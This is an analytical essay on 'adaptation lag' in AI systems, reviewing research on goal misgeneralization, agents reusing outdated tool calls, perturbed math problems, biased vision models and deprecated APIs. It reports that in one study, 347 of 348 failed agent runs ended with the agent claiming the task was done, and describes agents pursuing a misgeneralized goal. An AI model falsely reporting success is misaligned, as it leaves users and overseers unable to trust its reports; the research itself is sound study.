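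Trained models differ from incumbent firms in several ways. A model has no old product to protect, so cannibalization can't explain its behaviour. Unlike a workforce, it also doesn't learn on the job. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain that developers freeze a language model's weights before release because simply continuing to train on new data usually works badly. To add a lot of new data, developers most often discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together. This can cost millions of dollars, but they don't have to persuade staff or reorganise departments. However, every copy of a model has the same weights and so the same weaknesses, whereas the 129 firms that entered the disk-drive industry could each make different mistakes.

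A model can therefore be out of date in two ways. Between training runs, its weights stay fixed while the world changes. If a software library renames a function in March and the model's data end in January, the model can't produce the new name, and any lag is the developer's. The developer may have good reason to wait, since retraining after every small change would cost more than it saved. Within a task, the model can often read about the change, because the new name is in the user's message or can be found with a search. If the model still uses the old name, its failure looks much more like Kasper's.

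Even then, the failure may have a cause other than lag. The model may have lacked information that the researchers assumed it had, misread what the user wanted, or been unable to do the new task. Each test below needs checking against these alternatives.

The firm cases suggest four predictions. They are inferences from the cases, not findings about AI:

- Skill survives while its aim goes wrong. Makers of 14-inch drives could build good 8-inch drives, but their skill went on serving mainframe customers.
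- Rearranging familiar parts does more harm than replacing one part. This follows from the idea of architectural knowledge.
- Heavier training on a pattern makes it more persistent, as extra practice did in one version of the water-jar experiment.
- A system can state that conditions have changed and still act as before. Polaroid's 1984 report forecast electronic photography, and the company kept investing in film.

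### Agents that run to where the coin used to be

The best-known evidence that a skill can persist after it stops serving its purpose comes from a simple video game, CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents, which are systems that choose a series of actions, to play it. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beyond obstacles and enemies. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still got through the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

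Another of their agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra ones.

A count of successes can hide this kind of failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference could have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

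As predicted, the agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong aim, though the cause was missing information. In training, getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward, so nothing in the agent's history favoured the coin. During the replication's test the agent received no rewards at all, so it had no sign that running to the end had stopped being rewarded. Kasper, by contrast, had years of complaints. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels, the failure became much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

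Like Yudkowsky, Langosco and colleagues cite the human appetite for rich food. The comparison is apt, but they trained small networks on one game, so their result is mainly of historical interest.

### Tools that change without notice

An experiment with language models comes much closer to comparing incumbents with entrants. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents built on six models use a calendar, a task list and a mail service. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one calendar version called the people at a meeting "attendees" and the other called them "guests".

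Experienced agents first completed a task successfully on one version of the service, then got a similar task on either the same version or the other one, without being told of any change. A third group went straight to the final task. If an agent used the old field name, the service accepted the request but stored a meeting without participants.

| What the current documentation contained | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
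|---|---|---|---|
| All the details needed | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| The range of a number but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The percentages are shares of final tasks completed correctly. After a silent change, the experienced agents did worse than the novices under both kinds of documentation, and they seldom detected the change. With full documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

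The bottom row is weaker evidence of lag than it looks. In those tests, the user had explained in an earlier request what the numbers meant, for example that priority 4 was the highest. The service then reversed the scale, and the documentation did not mention the change. An agent that kept to the user's explanation was following the best information it had, although it could have checked the stored result afterwards. The novices did better partly because their default guess was sometimes right.

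With full documentation, the agents could have found the answer in a single search. Skipping the search can still be sensible if tools rarely change, because it saves effort. An instruction to read the documentation raised the average number of model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 when the agents' experience was still valid, and raised the success rate from 46 to 99 percent when their experience was out of date. Suppose that preventing one failed task is worth 100 extra model calls. Checking is then worth the 0.7 extra calls if more than about 1.3 percent of tasks involve a changed tool (0.7 / (0.53 × 100)).

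In some runs, the agent didn't need to look up the change, because the material it received with the request included the tool's current definition, which listed "guests". Experienced agents still succeeded only 49 percent of the time in these runs, so a failure to look up the change can't explain the result. They had the information, the instruction was clear and novices could do the task, which makes this the best evidence of adaptation lag in any of these tests.

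These agents still had the right aim, however, but followed an outdated procedure, which is closer to Kasper's case than to the coin experiment. In related tasks where they needed information from earlier work, their first request had the right content, such as the right participants, in 95 to 100 percent of runs. The prediction about misdirected skill therefore has good support in game-playing agents, but it does not describe these tool users.

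Behavior varied across models. Qwen3.8-Flash checked the stored result after each request and nearly always corrected its mistakes. The six models did not include GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

### Problems that need a new method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, ran the nearest thing to a test of rearranged parts. They took 279 difficult competition problems and had mathematically trained students edit each one twice, changing as little of the wording as possible. After one edit, the original method still worked. After the other, it didn't. These are some of the results, as percentages of problems solved:

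| Model | Original problem | Old method still works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse when a problem needed a new method. But the editors also deliberately made those problems harder, so a model with no bias toward the old method would probably have lost points too. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to remembered methods. If that sample is representative, remembered methods account for at most 9 points of o1-mini's loss (0.4 × 21.5), and greater difficulty or ordinary mistakes account for the rest.

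In one example of this error, the original problem asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are sitting together, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three speak in a set order, and each speaker must sit next to the one before. The answer is now 1/36, because the second speaker has to be in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. It solved the edited problem in 10 of 20 attempts, so it had the necessary skill.

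Another error is better described as a misread instruction. The original problem asked for every integer that satisfied an equation, and the edited version asked only for the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini gave a list of integers. The list in the published example begins with the correct answer, so the model did the mathematics well enough but answered the wrong question.

Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before giving them the edited problem. This helped on some of the problems that needed a new method and hurt on others, so most models' scores improved by less than 5 points. An old solution can both supply useful knowledge and mislead, as old habits did for the aligner makers.

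### Familiar pictures with one thing changed

Tests with pictures suggest that changing a single part of something familiar can cause many errors, though it should cause few if rearrangement is what does the harm. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. They made changes such as adding a leg to pictures of birds and mammals or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy at counting was 17.05 percent, and 75.70 percent of their answers matched the familiar version.

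The perfect scores on the original pictures are weak evidence that the models can count, because a model can say that a chicken has two legs without counting them. Poor counting alone doesn't explain the errors on the altered pictures, since accuracy rose by 21.09 points when Vo and colleagues removed the background. The models could do some of the counting when there was less to suggest the usual answer.

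This is still not quite adaptation lag, even though the information was in the picture and at least one version of the question explicitly told the model to count. Chickens have not changed, so expecting two legs is still a good rule that fails on a rare exception, whereas Kasper's rule about processing errors had stopped being a good one.

Newer models do better on the same test. The best of the five models scored 20.25 percent in 2025. *SABRE* (2026) reports 60.3 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, though the two scores may not be based on exactly the same questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 22.3 percent on a new set of pictures designed to find blind spots. The weakness remains, but a set designed to expose failures can't show how common they are in ordinary use.

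The prediction about rearranged parts has therefore not been fairly tested. The mathematics results fit it but don't separate the effect of rearrangement from that of difficulty. The pictures and the renamed calendar field show that changing one part can be enough to make these systems fail, so such changes are not fairly harmless for them. A fair test would compare a tool that swaps the roles of two familiar fields with one that renames a single field, using tools that novices find equally easy.

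One result does fit Henderson and Clark's argument that people overlook a change when all the parts look familiar. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents repeated their old usage 69 percent of the time when the tool definition showed the change, and 99 percent of the time when a number kept its range but changed its meaning. But the definition did not show the second change, and that alone may explain the difference.

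### Whether practice makes a pattern persist

More experience with a tool made the models worse at adapting when it silently changed. Their success rate after a change fell from 46 percent with one earlier task to 33 percent with three and 26 percent with ten, while it stayed between 97 and 100 percent when the tool had not changed. The experience was only text in the conversation, and the models' weights stayed the same. Ten successes are better evidence than one that a tool is stable, so some of the extra confidence was reasonable.

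Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about the weights in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They trained seven models on records of agents completing tasks in simulated homes, a science laboratory and an online shop. At several points in training, they tested the models on recorded situations, but with a new task for which the recorded action was wrong. For example, if the original shopper had chosen blue, the new task might ask for red. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on.

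Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that a model can predict a recorded action either from what the task requires or by continuing the sequence of actions before it. Both methods work on the training records, so training does not force the model to use the task. Langosco's agents went past the coin because of the same ambiguity. Liu and colleagues also measured attention, which is roughly how much each part of the input influences the model's calculations. As training continued, attention to the task description generally fell and attention to the current situation rose.

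These models were given the new task, so they were not missing information. But nobody told them that the task had changed, and the history in the prompt was still from the old one. A model that repeats the old action in this test is ignoring an instruction. The test does not show whether it would also be slow to follow an announced change.

Changes to training can reduce this tendency. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that applies when the recorded response becomes too easy to predict under a similar but different task. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the penalty reduced repetition of the old action and raised average success on unfamiliar types of task from 42.5 to 47.6 percent.

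Tests with images give more mixed evidence. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2 percent of original images but only 15.1 percent of altered ones, and 84.5 percent of its answers to the altered ones followed the usual pattern. With industrial images, it did better on the altered set (85.1 percent) than on the originals (72.6 percent). Training data may include fewer pictures of industrial parts, leaving models with a weaker bias toward the usual pattern. That would fit the prediction, but nobody has measured it.

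Dohare and colleagues studied a different effect of long training, which they call loss of plasticity. They gave image-recognition networks thousands of short tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks got up to 88 percent right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, they were learning about as poorly as a much simpler linear network, or worse.

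Loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn, resembles an ageing firm, but it need not involve attachment to any old pattern. The performance of a simulated walking robot trained under constant conditions also collapsed after an early improvement. The network's ability to learn was impaired even though it had no change to adapt to. The effect also depends on the type of network, since *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents evidence that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity.

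Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss by resetting a tiny proportion of little-used units to random values at each step. The reset units work a little like the newcomers in March's simulation. The researchers did not test large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. Their result is a warning to developers who want to keep training one network for years, but has little bearing on a model with frozen weights.

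The prediction about practice is fairly well supported, both for experience within a conversation and for further training on records of similar tasks. Loss of plasticity is a different problem, so it should not count as extra support.

### Stating a change and acting as before

Some models restate the new conditions correctly and then act on the old ones. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that began by restating the task. In one later test, the model wrote that it had to put two cellphones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original recording. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash noted that a tool's definition no longer listed a field but kept the field anyway, explaining, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

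These examples show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. Xu's experienced agents usually failed by overlooking the change. Before acting, most gave no sign of having noticed it, and they referred to their earlier success about as often when it was out of date as when it was valid.

Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let the agent either act or ask a question. In the online shop test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions, and before 920 of them it acknowledged that it did not know what the user wanted. A second model judged that all 920 depended on the missing details. But the agent's earlier choices gave some clue to the user's wishes, and guessing from them is a response to missing information, even if asking would have been better. The result shows a gap between what the system stated and what it did, but it does not show that the system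 was still acting on old conditions.

Warnings did little to help Xu's agents unless they appeared next to the final request. Version numbers and a notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46 to 50 percent. An instruction to check the documentation, included in the standing instructions at the start, lowered it to 29 percent. The agents followed that instruction in 98 percent of earlier tasks but only 4 percent of final ones. When the same instruction appeared next to the final request, every agent checked. So the agents could change their behaviour at once, like the people who found Luchins's short solution after a warning, but they mostly stopped following the standing instruction once they had a success to copy.

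### Recovery after feedback

The changed services in *Experience Rot* gave no error message, so the failures persisted. When an agent used the old format and then looked at the stored result, it corrected the mistake in 94 of 97 runs.

Clear feedback did not always work. In another test, the service returned the stored meeting or task after every request, and success rose from 45 to 79 percent. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the mistake and did nothing about it. This resembles how Kasper handled complaints.

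Checking can also become a habit. Xu and colleagues wrote a history for some agents in which the earlier task ended with a check of the stored result. These agents copied the check along with the outdated request, and 88 percent of them succeeded. Relying on a past procedure therefore does less harm when the procedure includes a check that can show it no longer works.

Over longer periods, trouble adapting is often temporary. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) followed 20 models through sequences of tasks in 18 changing environments. Where changes came at the same point for a whole group, average performance dropped and then recovered. This pattern looks more like time spent learning than a routine that persists until someone rebuilds it.

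Recovery also depends on how a system uses its memory. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a robot agent that kept relying on old memories after an unannounced rule change. After the change, it scored slightly worse in familiar situations than a simpler memory system (0.298 compared with 0.317). A rule for detecting stale memories raised its score by only 0.027.

The agent in *EvoBelief* (2026) writes down rules about its environment and runs experiments to test them. In one episode, it concluded that a door would open whenever it held the blue key. The rule ignored whether the door was already open or locked, and the agent dropped it within three decisions of finding this out. After the environment's rules changed without notice, the agent performed at least as well as before by the last dozen episodes of every trial sequence used in developing the method. A version that could not revise its rules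 used all its permitted decisions in every episode and made 178 model calls an episode, compared with 98 for the full agent.

### Old programming interfaces

Software offers the clearest examples of lag between training runs. Programs call functions in shared libraries through an application programming interface (API). A library's maintainers sometimes deprecate a function, meaning they advise people to stop using it and may later remove it. A model trained on old code will tend to suggest the old function. Earlier research cited in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) found that 37.4 percent of the API calls GPT-3.5 generated were to deprecated functions.

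Programmers are also slow to stop using deprecated functions. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a study that found they eventually replace only 22 percent of deprecated uses. Some of that delay is probably reasonable, since old functions often keep working for years. A model that suggests a deprecated function may be accurately reproducing what programmers still do.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models, most of them small or old by 2026 standards, would use new information. The prompts described 270 library updates from after December 2023. When given only a short description of an update, the models made some use of the update in 74.64 percent of cases, and 42.55 percent of the resulting programs ran. When the models also had full documentation, 66.36 percent ran, which shows that missing information caused many of the failures.

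Old habits caused fewer of these failures than the paper's title suggests. Ashik and colleagues classed 42.1 percent of the answers that failed to adopt an update as omissions and only 16.4 percent as uses of the old interface. If the same proportion held when the models had only a short description, uses of the old interface would make up about 4 percent of all answers (0.254 × 0.164). Many of the programs that did adopt the update failed because of wrong or invented details, which suggests that the models lacked skill with the new function.

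Access to information is not always enough, either. In one case in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a coding assistant could search the web for the function it needed and still failed. This single case does not show that an old habit caused the failure.

Developers can shorten the lag without retraining the whole model. One method detects a deprecated function call in the output, replaces it and lets the model continue. This fixes the program but leaves the outdated knowledge in the weights. Model editing changes selected weights to make the new function more likely, while unlearning tries to remove the tendency to produce the old one. Firms have no equally direct way to change a belief held by thousands of employees. Because developers have these methods, a model that stays out of date for years probably reflects its developer's priorities more than inertia in the model.

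### How fast systems adapt to unfamiliar environments

Models have recently become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a test in which an agent has to work out the rules and goal of small game-like environments by acting in them. The score depends on how efficiently the agent acts compared with people.

Scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

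| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Only the two Standard scores measure progress between models, and a rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in about two months is very fast. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The gap between Astra's own two scores comes from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Some of the low scores therefore reflected lost memory rather than slowness to adapt.

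These results are limited evidence about adaptation lag because the environments are new to the agent. Like an entrant firm, it has no successful procedure to give up. In *Experience Rot*, novices also did well, while agents with a past success failed. To test whether Astra lags, a researcher would have to let it succeed many times under one rule, change the rule without notice, and compare it with a fresh copy.
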